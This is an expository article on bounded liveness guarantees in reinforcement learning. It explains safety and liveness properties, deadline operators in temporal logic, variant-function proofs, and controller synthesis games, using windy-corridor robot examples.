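# Bounded liveness guarantees in reinforcement learning: proving that an agent reaches its goal within k steps

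## Safety, liveness and deadlines

In reinforcement learning, a bounded liveness guarantee is an assurance that a trained agent will reach a stated goal within a fixed number of steps, k. It usually comes with a safety condition that must hold along the way. For example, a warehouse robot might be guaranteed to reach its charging dock within 40 steps without ever driving onto the stairs. These terms come from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about every possible run of a program. They carry over to learned agents with few changes because an agent acting in an environment also produces runs, which are sequences of states.

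### Agents, environments and average scores

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. The agent's *policy*, often a neural network, is the rule by which it picks actions. The standard model is the Markov decision process. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, s_0)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ is a finite set of actions, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states for each state and action, and $s_0$ is the initial state. One run of the agent produces an infinite sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, called a *trace*.

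Training usually aims at a high *value*, which is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R(s_i)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_i)$ the reward in the state at step $i$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1.

A policy's value is an average over runs, so a policy with a high value can still have some very bad runs. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it arrives at the dock and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A short route over a ramp takes 5 steps and works 90% of the time; otherwise the robot gets stuck for good. A long route takes 12 steps and always works. The ramp scores $0.9 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.53$ and the long route $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$, so the less reliable route has the higher value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the long route scores higher (about 0.89 against 0.86), though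 the robot and the building are unchanged. Even then, we can't tell from the score alone that the route always works, because a five-step route that works 93% of the time scores roughly the same.

The guarantees available for a single run depend on what the environment may do. A Markov decision process assigns a probability to each possible next state. Verification often uses a simpler model that lists the possible next states without probabilities, so a guarantee has to hold whichever of them occurs. In an example where the dock is three moves away, the robot's wheels sometimes slip, leaving it where it is for that step. If slips are independent and have probability 0.1, the robot arrives within 3 steps with probability 0.729, within 5 steps with probability 0.991, and eventually with probability 1, but arrival within k steps is not certain for any k. If the model allows a slip at any step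 and gives no probability, the wheels may slip every time, so even eventual arrival is not guaranteed. Guaranteeing a deadline requires a further assumption. For example, if the wheels slip at most twice per run, the robot arrives within 5 steps.

In the plain model, a policy meets a requirement if every trace it can produce satisfies the requirement. In a Markov decision process, the usual measure is the probability that a trace satisfies it.

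### What a finite piece of a trace can settle

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the requirements on a program into *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he explains that he was generalising partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (the program does stop), two notions from Robert Floyd's work on sequential programs. He needed something broader because few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop. Lamport defined safety precisely in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness*.

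Alpern and Schneider treat every run as infinite. If a run ends, they repeat its final state forever, a convention that also suits a training episode that stops at the goal. A property is simply a set of traces. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a trace $\sigma$. A property $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

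where $\beta$ ranges over infinite continuations. In words: whenever a trace violates $P$, some finite part of it already contains the violation, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

where $\alpha$ ranges over finite sequences of states. Here no beginning, however unpromising, rules out success.

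"The robot is never on the stairs" is a safety property, since a single state on the stairs refutes it. "The robot eventually reaches the dock" is a liveness property, and a million steps without reaching the dock don't refute it because the robot might reach it on the next step.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also note that only the set of all traces, which excludes nothing, belongs to both classes. The division matters in practice because the two classes need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states and that the agent never leaves. A liveness proof uses a variant function, whose value cannot keep decreasing forever.

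The same definitions also describe what an observer can conclude during a run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies a logic in which the verdict on a finite observation is true if every infinite continuation satisfies the property, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. The verdict on "eventually the dock" can change from unknown to true but never to false, while the verdict on "never the stairs" can change to false but never to true.

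### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to computer science in 1977, gives a compact notation for such properties. Its formulas combine statements about single states with a few operators:

- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$, *next*: $\varphi$ holds one step from now.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, *always*: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, *eventually*: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
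- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, *until*: $\psi$ holds at some step $j$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before $j$.

Some authors write □ instead of $\mathsf{G}$ for always and ◇ instead of $\mathsf{F}$ for eventually. Yang and colleagues show that standard benchmark tasks fit the notation naturally. Cart-Pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, can be written as $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{up}$, and Mountain-Car, where a weak car has to climb out of a valley, as $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$.

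The operator "until" comes closest to what a robot's owner wants, but the formula $\mathit{safe}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{goal}$ is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because nothing the robot does later can make up for an unsafe state before the goal. It is not a safety property because a robot that stays safe forever but never reaches the goal violates it, yet at no particular moment. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that splits into a safety part (nothing forbidden happens before the goal) and a liveness part (the robot eventually reaches the goal).

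A deadline needs no new machinery. *Eventually within k* abbreviates a finite list of alternatives,

$$\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\varphi \;=\; \varphi \vee \mathsf{X}\varphi \vee \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\varphi \vee \dots \vee \mathsf{X}^k\varphi,$$

with $k+1$ terms, because the present state counts as step 0. In the same way $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}_{\le k}\,\psi$ means "until" with the extra demand that $j \le k$.

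### Why a deadline makes arrival a safety property

If a trace violates $\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{goal}$, none of the states $s_0, \dots, s_k$ is a goal state. Every trace that begins with these $k+1$ states also violates the formula, whatever states follow. Bounded liveness is therefore a safety property, because a safety property is one whose every violation is already determined by a finite prefix of the trace. Only the set of all traces is both a safety and a liveness property, so despite its name, bounded liveness is not a liveness property except in the trivial case where every trace satisfies the formula.

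Because a deadline turns reaching a goal into a safety property, an agent can violate safety by doing nothing, contrary to the usual intuition. A parked robot satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$ forever, yet it violates $\mathsf{F}_{\le 40}\,\mathit{dock}$ at step 40. The forbidden event is the deadline passing before the robot docks. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed the same shift in real-time systems, where requiring a response within a set time, rather than eventually, turns a classic liveness property into something much like safety. He attributes this to the passage of time. This is easy to overlook when time is counted in steps, because an infinite trace always reaches step k.

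Lamport remarks in his retrospective that adding suitable variables to the state turns any safety property into an invariant. For a deadline, the added variable is a step counter that runs from 0 to k, with one more value for "goal already reached". The property then becomes the invariant that the counter never reaches k with the goal still unreached. A model with $n$ states grows to at most $n(k+2)$ states. The agent may also need to see the counter, since the right action in a given state can depend on how many steps remain.

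A robot twenty cells from the dock with three steps left can no longer meet the deadline, but its trace does not refute the formula until step k. This is because the definitions range over all sequences of states, including those that no robot could produce. Finding the states from which the robot cannot meet the deadline requires a model of the environment as well as the formula.

The bound also limits how long the agent takes to reach the goal, which "eventually" does not, even when the goal is certain to be reached. For example, a door on the robot's route might always open in the end, but after a delay with no upper limit. Every run gets through, so $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ holds on all of them. But for any k there is a run in which the door stays shut for more than k steps, so no deadline can be guaranteed.

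### Three requirements that look alike

"Reach the goal in time and stay safe" has at least three readings, which are easy to mix up:

1. Reach the goal once within k steps and stay safe until then: $\mathit{safe}\;\mathsf{U}_{\le k}\;\mathit{goal}$. This is a *reach-avoid* requirement with a deadline. As written, it leaves open whether the goal state itself is safe; to require that, one replaces $\mathit{goal}$ by $\mathit{goal} \wedge \mathit{safe}$.
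2. Reach the goal within k steps and stay safe forever: $\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{goal} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$.
3. Answer every request within k steps: $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{answer})$.

The three requirements give different results on the following trace, with k = 4. The robot crosses the hall, reaches the dock at step 3, then leaves and drives onto the stairs at step 5. A parcel request comes in at step 6, and the robot answers it at step 11. The reach-avoid requirement holds from step 3 onward. The requirement to reach the dock and stay safe forever fails at step 5. The request requirement fails at step 10, when four steps have passed without an answer.

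All three are safety properties, since every violation shows up in a finite part of the trace. For requests, this depends on the bound. *Reactive Safety* (2011) gives the example of a coffee machine that, after someone presses the button, must either eventually start brewing or signal a failure at once. This is not a safety property, because nothing limits the number of steps before brewing starts, but adding a limit makes it one. Ouaknine and Worrell's *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* studies a safety fragment of a real-time logic that can express both invariants and time-bounded responses, so this combination is already familiar in verification.

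Only the reach-avoid requirement is always decided within a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues call a formula *finitary* if there is a fixed horizon $H$ such that any two traces with the same first $H$ states get the same verdict. For $\mathit{safe}\;\mathsf{U}_{\le k}\;\mathit{goal}$, the first $k+1$ states suffice. The other two requirements have no such horizon, so a finite observation can refute them but never confirm them. A robot that docked on time and has been safe for a year can still drive onto the stairs tomorrow, and however many requests it has answered, another can come in.

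| Requirement | Can a finite part of the trace refute it? | Can a finite part confirm it? | Finitary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$ | yes | no | no |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ | no | yes | no |
| $\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{goal}$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $\mathit{safe}\;\mathsf{U}_{\le k}\;\mathit{goal}$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{goal} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$ | yes | no | no |
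| $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{answer})$ | yes | no | no |

The last column matters for learning because Yang and colleagues prove that finitary formulas are the only ones for which an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from finitely many samples in every environment.

Papers use these terms differently, so it is worth checking the formula behind any published guarantee. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) uses "finitary liveness" for the requirement that *some* bound exists, without specifying it. It uses "bounded liveness" for the requirement that eventually, good events happen within a given bound of $d$ transitions. If "eventually" allows late events during an initial stretch of unknown length, no finite observation can refute the requirement, so it is not a safety property.

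### What can stand behind a guarantee

A formula specifies a claim about an agent, but there are very different ways to justify that claim. The oldest is a proof rule, in which a person or a program provides an invariant and a variant function and checks a condition on every step the agent can take. An algorithm can instead treat the agent and its environment as opponents in a game, solve the game, and extract a policy that wins from every state where winning is possible. If the agent learns its policy, a shield between the agent and the environment can remove or replace actions that would break the requirement. If training has already produced a network, a solver can use the network and a model of the environment to search for a run that misses the deadline. If the environment behaves randomly, a certificate (a function of the state whose conditions a checker can verify) can bound the probability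 of failure or the expected time to the goal. Without a model, the only evidence is sampled experience, which can support at best statistical conclusions.

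## How a variant function and an invariant prove arrival within k steps

The standard way to prove that an agent reaches its goal is to find a variant function that decreases at every step. This method comes from proofs that a program terminates. If each decrease has a known minimum size, the function's starting value also limits how many steps the agent can take to reach the goal.

### Termination proofs for programs

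Alan Turing described the method in June 1949 in a Cambridge talk, *Checking a Large Routine*, whose text Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing's example computes the factorial $n!$ using only additions. An outer loop raises a counter $r$ from 1 to $n$, and an inner loop with its own counter $s$ performs $r$ additions each time. Turing wanted the programmer to write down assertions about the machine's state at marked points, so that a checker could verify them separately and in any order. To show that the routine stops, the programmer adds a quantity that keeps decreasing and vanishes at the end. Turing's choice was

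$$2^{80}(n-r) + 2^{40}(r-s) + p,$$

where $p$ is 6 at the routine's first marked point, 0 at its last, and somewhere between at the others. Many steps lower only $p$. When the inner loop finishes and $r$ goes up by one, $p$ jumps from 1 to 5 and the middle term grows by $2^{40}$, but the first term falls by $2^{80}$, which outweighs both.

Turing added that the checker can also estimate the running time if the decreasing quantity is an upper bound on the time left. His own integer is a very loose upper bound. He assumes $n! < 2^{40}$, so $n$ is at most 14. For $n = 14$, the integer starts at around $10^{25}$, while the routine performs 91 additions.

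Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method systematic. He attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart, together with a function whose values lie in a *well-ordered* set, which has no infinite decreasing sequence. For each command, the prover shows that if the proposition at the entrance is true, then the proposition at the exit is true and the function's value has decreased. Checking each command separately is therefore enough to prove that every run terminates.

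The most obvious function in Floyd's method is the number of steps left, or an upper bound on it. Floyd also allowed tuples of integers, compared in dictionary order from the first entry, which can prove termination without bounding the number of steps. In the earlier example of a door with unlimited delay, the pair is $(1, 0)$ until the robot reaches the door. It then drops to $(0, n)$, where $n$ is the delay, and counts down to $(0, 0)$. The starting pair $(1, 0)$ does not limit $n$. In *A Closer Look at Termination* (1975), Katz and Manna compared Floyd's method with others, including one that bounds a counter for each loop, and judged that the counters gave the most information about a program's complexity.

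In current tools the programmer writes the invariant and the variant next to each other. Filliâtre checks Turing's routine this way in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, using the verification tool Why3. In his version, the outer loop starts from $r = 0$. Its invariant is $0 \le r \le n$ and $u = r!$, where $u$ holds the running result, and its variant is $n - r$. The invariant keeps the variant from going below zero, so the outer loop runs at most $n$ times.

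### The rule for an agent

Once training has fixed the policy, the agent and its environment form a closed loop, which for a proof is equivalent to a program that repeats one loop body. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats both the variants of computer science, also called ranking functions, and the energy-like functions of control theory as certificates. It also describes work that constructs a controller and its certificate together.

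Write $s \to s'$ if $s'$ is a possible next state when the agent follows its policy in $s$. Let $G$ be the set of goal states. The rule needs a set of states $I$, a function $V$ from states to real numbers, and a fixed $\delta > 0$ such that:

1. Every starting state $s_0$ is in $I$.
2. If $s$ is in $I$ but not in $G$, and $s \to s'$, then $s'$ is in $I$.
3. If $s$ is in $I$ but not in $G$, then $V(s) > 0$.
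4. If $s$ is in $I$ but not in $G$, and $s \to s'$, then $V(s') \le V(s) - \delta$.

Every run from $s_0$ then reaches $G$ within $\lceil V(s_0)/\delta \rceil$ steps, where the brackets round up.

For the proof, suppose a run has not reached $G$ by step $n$, so that $s_0, \dots, s_n$ all lie outside $G$. By condition 1 the first of them is in $I$, and by condition 2 so is each one after it. Condition 4 therefore applies to each of the first $n$ steps, which gives

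$$V(s_n) \le V(s_0) - n\delta.$$

The left side is positive by condition 3, so $n < V(s_0)/\delta$. This is false for $n = \lceil V(s_0)/\delta \rceil$, so the run must have reached $G$ by then. With several starting states, the deadline $k$ is the largest of their bounds.

If $I$ contains no unsafe states, the same four checks also prove the reach-avoid requirement with a deadline. They also show that the goal state the agent reaches is safe, because condition 2 covers the last step. They prove nothing about what happens after the goal, which doesn't matter if the episode ends there. If the agent continues and has to stay safe forever, condition 2 must also hold for steps from goal states.

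The proof never uses condition 4 on the step that enters $G$, so we can drop it for that step. $V$ may then be zero outside the goal. The full condition rules this out for a non-negative $V$, because the next step would take $V$ below zero. A run still outside $G$ at step $n$ now satisfies only $n \le V(s_0)/\delta$, so the bound becomes $\lfloor V(s_0)/\delta \rfloor + 1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, if $V$ runs through 3, 2, 1, 0 and the agent enters the goal only after the 0, the agent takes four steps rather than three. The two bounds differ only when $V(s_0)/\delta$ is a whole number.

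A variant always exists when the guarantee is true. If a policy reaches the goal within $k$ steps whatever the environment does, the worst-case number of steps left is a variant with $\delta = 1$. Controller synthesis computes the best possible variant, called the rank, which is the smallest worst-case number of steps that any policy can achieve. It is difficult to find a variant that is simple enough to check.

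### A corridor with wind

A small example shows the rule at work. A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The goal is cell 0, and cell 6 is a hazard, say a stairwell, which the robot cannot leave once it has entered. In the cells between, the robot has two actions:

- *Step* moves it one cell towards the goal.
- *Wait* lets the wind act, which either leaves the robot in place or pushes it one cell towards the hazard.

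For the policy that always steps, let $V$ be the cell number, $I$ the set of cells 0 to 5, and $\delta = 1$. All four conditions hold. From cell 3 the bound is $\lceil 3/1 \rceil = 3$, and the robot takes three steps, through cells 2 and 1 to 0. From cell 5 it takes five. Since $I$ excludes the stairwell at cell 6, the robot also avoids that hazard. The policy that always waits has no variant, because the wind may leave the robot where it is forever. Three gusts would also carry the robot from cell 3 into the stairwell.

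The state may also have to include information about the environment. The earlier robot's wheels slip at most twice per run, and a slip leaves the distance to the dock unchanged, so the distance alone is not a variant. If the state also records how many slips remain, the distance plus the remaining slips is a variant, because each step lowers one or the other by 1. This proves that the robot reaches the dock within 5 steps.

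### Why the variant proves nothing without the invariant

Always stepping satisfies condition 4 in cells 1 to 5 but not in cell 6, where $V$ stays at 6. The proof still holds because the robot never reaches cell 6 from $I$. Being able to ignore unreachable cells matters more with learned policies. Suppose training has produced a policy that steps in cells 1 to 3 but waits in cells 4 and 5, which the robot seldom visited. With $I$ equal to cells 0 to 3, the rule still proves arrival from cell 3 within 3 steps. The waiting doesn't affect a robot that starts in cell 3, but one that starts in cell 4 may never reach the goal.

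The invariant reduces the number of states in which $V$ has to fall. Floyd's condition has the same form, since the prover may assume that the entrance proposition is true when showing the decrease. Checking only the states in the invariant is valid only if the agent stays inside that set. Suppose a policy steps in every cell except cell 2, where it waits. Tests of cells 1, 3, 4 and 5 show that $V$ falls by exactly 1 each time. But from cell 3 the robot steps to cell 2, where the wind may hold it or push it back to cell 3, and this can repeat forever. The test results are correct, but the tested cells violate condition 2 because the step from cell 3 leads out of them. A variant checked only on sampled states has the same gap unless the samples include every state the agent can reach.

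### A variant that falls only once every m steps

Many good policies pause or back up on the way to the goal, so that a natural choice of $V$ does not fall at every step. A weaker rule keeps conditions 1 to 3 and replaces condition 4 as follows: from every state $s$ in $I$ outside $G$, each run either reaches $G$ within $m$ steps or is, after $m$ steps, in a state where $V$ is at least $\delta$ lower than at $s$. The bound becomes

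$$m \left\lceil \frac{V(s_0)}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$

The proof is the same as before, applied to the states $s_0, s_m, s_{2m}, \dots$ only. Between these states $V$ may rise.

Suppose the corridor robot's motor has to rest every third step, so the state now includes the position in this cycle. In every three steps, the robot at worst moves two cells toward the goal and one cell back, so the cell number falls by at least 1. For a robot that starts in cell 3 with two moves before its next rest, the bound is $3 \times 3 = 9$. The actual worst case is 5 steps, through cells 2, 1, 2 and 1 to 0. A function that depends on both the cell and the cycle would give a bound of 5, so the simpler function's bound is four steps looser. The simpler function also takes more work to check, because the check has to follow every possible run for $m$ steps instead of one. $I$ still has to contain every state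 along the way, because a robot that is due to rest in cell 5 may end up in the stairwell even though its average progress is fine.

### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers have long used a similar tool, the *Lyapunov function*, to prove stability. As Abate describes it, this function has its minimum only at an equilibrium, the state where the system would come to rest, and decreases along every nearby trajectory. But the definition sets no minimum size for the decrease. If a Lyapunov function $V$ starts at 8 and halves at each step, it takes the values 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and never reaches its minimum of 0. If the goal is the equilibrium itself, the system never arrives.

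This changes if the goal is a region around the equilibrium. With the goal $V < 1$, the system starting from 8 arrives after 4 steps. The rule can prove this, though how tight the bound is depends on the function. Outside the goal $V$ is at least 1, so each halving lowers it by at least $\tfrac12$, and $\delta = \tfrac12$ gives a bound of 16. The logarithm does better. $\log_2 V$ falls by 1 at every step and is never negative outside the goal, but it is zero when $V = 1$, which is still outside. The version with the extra step therefore applies and gives $\lfloor 3 \rfloor + 1 = 4$, the exact number. More generally, if each step multiplies $V$ by at most $c < 1$, then $V$ falls below a threshold $\varepsilon \le V(s_0)$ within

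$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log (V(s_0)/\varepsilon)}{\log (1/c)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

steps. The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0.

### Variants in Event-B

Event-B is a method for developing systems in stages, from an abstract model to a detailed one. Each model, called a *machine*, has variables and events, and each event has a guard, the condition under which it may occur. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a lift that moves between the ground and top floors. When the developer adds events for opening and closing the doors, the doors may open and close forever, so that the lift never reaches the ground floor. To prevent this, Event-B requires a *convergent* event to lower a variant, here a natural number, and an *anticipated* event not to raise it. *Ordinary* events have neither restriction and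 may recur forever.

The same paper develops a vending machine whose variant is 1 while a refund is available and 0 otherwise. A refund sets it to 0, and only dispensing a snack sets it back to 1, so there is at most one refund between two snacks. This bound limits refunds but does not prove that a customer ever gets a snack. At this stage of the design the customer can keep paying forever, because paying is only anticipated, not convergent. In the final machine a stricter guard limits payments, and a new variant, the amount by which stock exceeds credit, makes paying convergent. An Event-B proof gives a deadline for a goal only if every event that can occur before the goal is convergent and at least one of them is always possible. The variant's starting value is then $k$.

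*TREBL* (Schewe, Ferrarotti et al., 2025) adds a temporal logic to Event-B, with a rule for proving that a machine eventually reaches a given condition. The rule's variant is a pair $(t, b)$, where $t$ takes values in a *well-founded* set (one with no infinite decreasing sequence) and $b$ is a variable that starts at 0. While the condition does not hold and $b = 0$, $t$ must be above its minimum, and every event must lower $t$ and leave $b$ at 0. The states with $b = 0$ therefore serve as $I$, and the rule matches the four conditions above except that it has no $\delta$. It proves only that the machine eventually reaches the condition, not that it does so within a fixed number of steps, since $t$ could be a pair like the one for the door. If $t$ is a natural number, its starting value limits the number of steps, but the rule's conclusion does not state this limit.

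A machine can also get stuck in a state where no event is possible, and there "every event lowers $t$" is trivially true. To prove the stronger property that a condition keeps recurring, Schewe and colleagues add the premise that the machine cannot stop in a state where the condition is false. Their rule for reaching a condition once lists no such premise, so it is safest to use that rule only for machines that cannot get stuck. The four-condition rule avoids the problem because its runs are infinite. A stuck robot repeats its state, so $V$ does not fall and condition 4 fails.

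Schewe and colleagues also prove that a suitable variant always exists in some more detailed version of the machine. In their construction for recurring conditions, the new machine first runs its events on a copy of the variables and lists the states it passes through. It then replays the list on the real variables, with the length of the list as the variant. A true property therefore never goes unproved for lack of a variant, but the construction does not help with a deadline, because the list's length is unknown before the run begins.

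### Variants for differential equations

Vehicles and robot arms move continuously, so they are often modeled with differential equations, and progress is measured as a rate instead of an amount per step. Tan and Platzer (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Liveness for Differential Equations*, derive variant rules for these models from a small set of logical axioms. In the basic rule, the variant $V$ must fall at a rate of at least $\varepsilon > 0$ until the system reaches the goal $V \le 0$. If $V$ starts at $V_0$, the system arrives within $V_0/\varepsilon$ units of time.

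One of their examples is a point that spirals in towards the origin, following $u' = -v - u$ and $v' = u - v$. It starts at distance 1, and the goal is to come within distance $\tfrac12$. Let $V = u^2 + v^2 - \tfrac14$, which starts at $\tfrac34$. $V$ falls at the rate $2(u^2 + v^2)$, which is at least $\tfrac12$ until the point reaches that distance, so the point arrives within $\tfrac32$ units of time. Solving the equations gives an arrival time of about 0.69. The rate approaches zero as the point nears the origin, which it never reaches, just as the halving sequence never reaches 0.

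In another example the point starts at distance 1 from the origin and spirals outwards, but it would spiral inwards if it were closer than $\tfrac12$. The goal is $u^2 + v^2 \ge 2$. The proof needs a *staging set*, a region that the point can leave only by entering the goal, which serves as the invariant. Tan and Platzer use the ring $1 \le u^2 + v^2 \le 2$. Inside it $u^2 + v^2$ grows at a rate of at least $\tfrac32$ and has to grow by 1, so the point reaches the goal within $\tfrac23$ of a time unit. Without the ring the variant would fail, because $u^2 + v^2$ shrinks near the origin.

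The outward spiral's solutions go to infinity in finite time, so they may end before the deadline. This problem does not arise when time is counted in steps. A proof has to rule it out, either by using only equations whose solutions exist for all time or, as here, by keeping the system in a bounded region until it reaches the goal.

Some of the rules give a time limit less directly. One requires only that $V$ keep falling throughout a closed and bounded staging set, with no stated minimum rate. A minimum rate still exists on such a set, and therefore so does a deadline, but finding the deadline requires calculating that rate. Another allows $V$ to rise at first, provided a higher derivative pushes it down at a guaranteed rate, as when a car rolls backwards before its engine pulls it uphill. The deadline then depends on the starting speed as well as the starting position.

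These rules are easy to get wrong. Tan and Platzer reviewed five lines of published work on the subject and had to correct four, often by adding an assumption such as boundedness. In continuous time, a system can leave the safe region at the very moment it crosses into the goal. Proving that it stays safe while outside the goal and that it reaches the goal therefore doesn't prove that it reaches the goal safely, though the inference is tempting.

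## What controller synthesis can enforce for safety, liveness and bounded liveness

Controller synthesis starts from a model of the environment and a requirement, whereas a proof with a variant function starts from a policy already chosen. A synthesis algorithm either computes a policy that meets the requirement or shows that no policy does. The standard approach treats the controller and the environment as two players in a game.

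In each state the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks the next state from those the model allows. The controller wins a run if the run satisfies the requirement. Treating the environment as an opponent covers everything it might do, even if it isn't actually hostile. The *winning region* is the set of states from which some policy wins against every behaviour of the environment. The literature on games uses *strategies*, which are more general than policies because a strategy may depend on the whole history of the run and may allow several actions, leaving the choice among them open.

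*Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that games about reaching a goal on finite graphs are *determined*, which means that from every state one of the two players has a winning strategy. From a state outside the agent's winning region, the opponent can therefore prevent the agent from reaching the goal, so no algorithm can find a policy that guarantees reaching it.

Two computations, one for safety and one for arrival, use the same operation. For a set of states $X$, let

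$$\mathrm{Pre}(X) = \{\, s : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible next states in } X \,\}.$$

These are the states from which the controller can force the run into $X$ in one step.

### Safety games: deleting states

To solve a safety game, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, start with every state that is not forbidden. They then look for a state where the controller cannot be sure of staying in the set, delete it, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete. In rounds, with $B$ the forbidden states and $S$ all states,

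$$W_0 = S \setminus B, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \mathrm{Pre}(W_i).$$

In the windy corridor, the robot can step towards the goal in cell 0, or wait and risk a gust towards the stairwell in cell 6. The algorithm has nothing to delete here, because even from cell 5, next to the stairwell, the robot can step safely to cell 4.

Suppose a stronger wind may blow the robot one cell towards the stairwell from cells 4 and 5, whichever action the robot takes. The first round deletes cell 5. The second deletes cell 4 because both actions there may lead to cell 5, even though neither leads directly to the stairwell. Cell 3 remains because a step takes the robot to cell 2. The winning region is cells 0 to 3, and a robot in cell 3 has to step.

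The deleted states are those from which the environment can force harm. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* states the general result that if one player cannot force a visit to a target from a given state, the other player can keep the run away from that target forever. A safety game is thus a reachability game in which the environment tries to force the run into a target, here the stairwell.

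### Reachability games: growing outward from the goal

For arrival the controller runs the computation in the other direction, starting with the goal states $G$ and adding states in layers:

$$R_0 = G, \qquad R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \mathrm{Pre}(R_i).$$

The *rank* of a state is the number of the first layer that contains it. In the corridor with the ordinary wind, $R_1$ adds cell 1, $R_2$ adds cell 2, and so on up to cell 5, so the rank of each of these cells is its number. No layer contains cell 6, so its rank is infinite. For a reach-avoid requirement, the algorithm keeps unsafe states out of every layer.

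On a finite graph, every layer before the last adds at least one state, so the growth stops and no finite rank exceeds the number of non-goal states. The whole computation takes time proportional to the number of edges.

Rank is also the tightest possible variant function. In a state of rank $i > 0$, the controller has an action whose possible next states all have rank at most $i-1$. If it always takes such an action, the rank falls by at least 1 per step, and the robot arrives within $\mathrm{rank}(s_0)$ steps. No policy can guarantee fewer. If a state has rank above $n$, the environment can answer any action with a next state of rank above $n-1$. After $n$ steps of this the rank is still above 0, so the robot has not reached the goal. Any variant $V$ that someone finds for any policy, with minimum decrease $\delta$, therefore satisfies

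$$\left\lceil \frac{V(s_0)}{\delta} \right\rceil \;\ge\; \mathrm{rank}(s_0).$$

### One more delay is harmless, endless delay is fatal

The two games differ in how much freedom they leave the controller. A safety game has a most permissive winning strategy, which allows every action whose possible next states all lie in the winning region. This strategy wins because the run never leaves the region. Allowing any other action would let the environment move to a state from which it can force harm. The strategy also needs no memory.

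This freedom is useful in practice. Brihaye and Goeminne (2023) point out in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* that a controller given only one good move is stuck if a bug makes that move unavailable. Bernet and colleagues add that an engineer who later refines a controller may need behaviour that a stricter strategy has ruled out. A learning agent can also optimise its reward only among the actions still open to it.

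Staying in the winning region doesn't guarantee arrival. In the corridor, that region is cells 0 to 5, so the rule allows waiting in cells 1 to 4. A robot in cell 3 on a calm day may wait forever and never reach the goal. No single wait loses the game, because the goal is still within reach afterward.

A limit on waiting fixes this, but a higher limit is always more permissive. "Wait at most once, never in cell 5, and otherwise step" is a winning strategy, and it still wins if the limit is raised to two waits or a hundred. A strategy that allowed everything permitted under every finite limit would also allow waiting forever. In *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, Goeminne and Monmege reduce the problem to a game with two positions, in which the player can either stay put or move to the target. Allowing up to $k$ delays wins for every $k$, and each increase in $k$ adds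 new behaviour.

Bernet and colleagues prove the general result for parity games, which can encode any requirement in linear temporal logic. Suppose an infinite run stays inside the winning region but loses. For each finite beginning of that run, some winning strategy follows the beginning and then switches to a fixed winning strategy. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these beginnings, so it would also allow the losing run. A most permissive winning strategy therefore exists only if every run that stays in the winning region wins, which makes the game equivalent to a safety game. Some reachability games meet this condition. For instance, without the wait action, the corridor robot could only step, and every run from cells 1 to 5 would reach the goal.

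*Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022) describes the freedom that remains by capturing all winning strategies with a pair of permissive ones: a *deferring* strategy that stays in the winning region and a *non-deferring* strategy that gets closer to the goal at every step. The agent may defer for as long as it likes if it eventually switches. This describes the set exactly, but "eventually switches" is itself a liveness requirement, so an observer can never establish that an agent will put off the switch forever.

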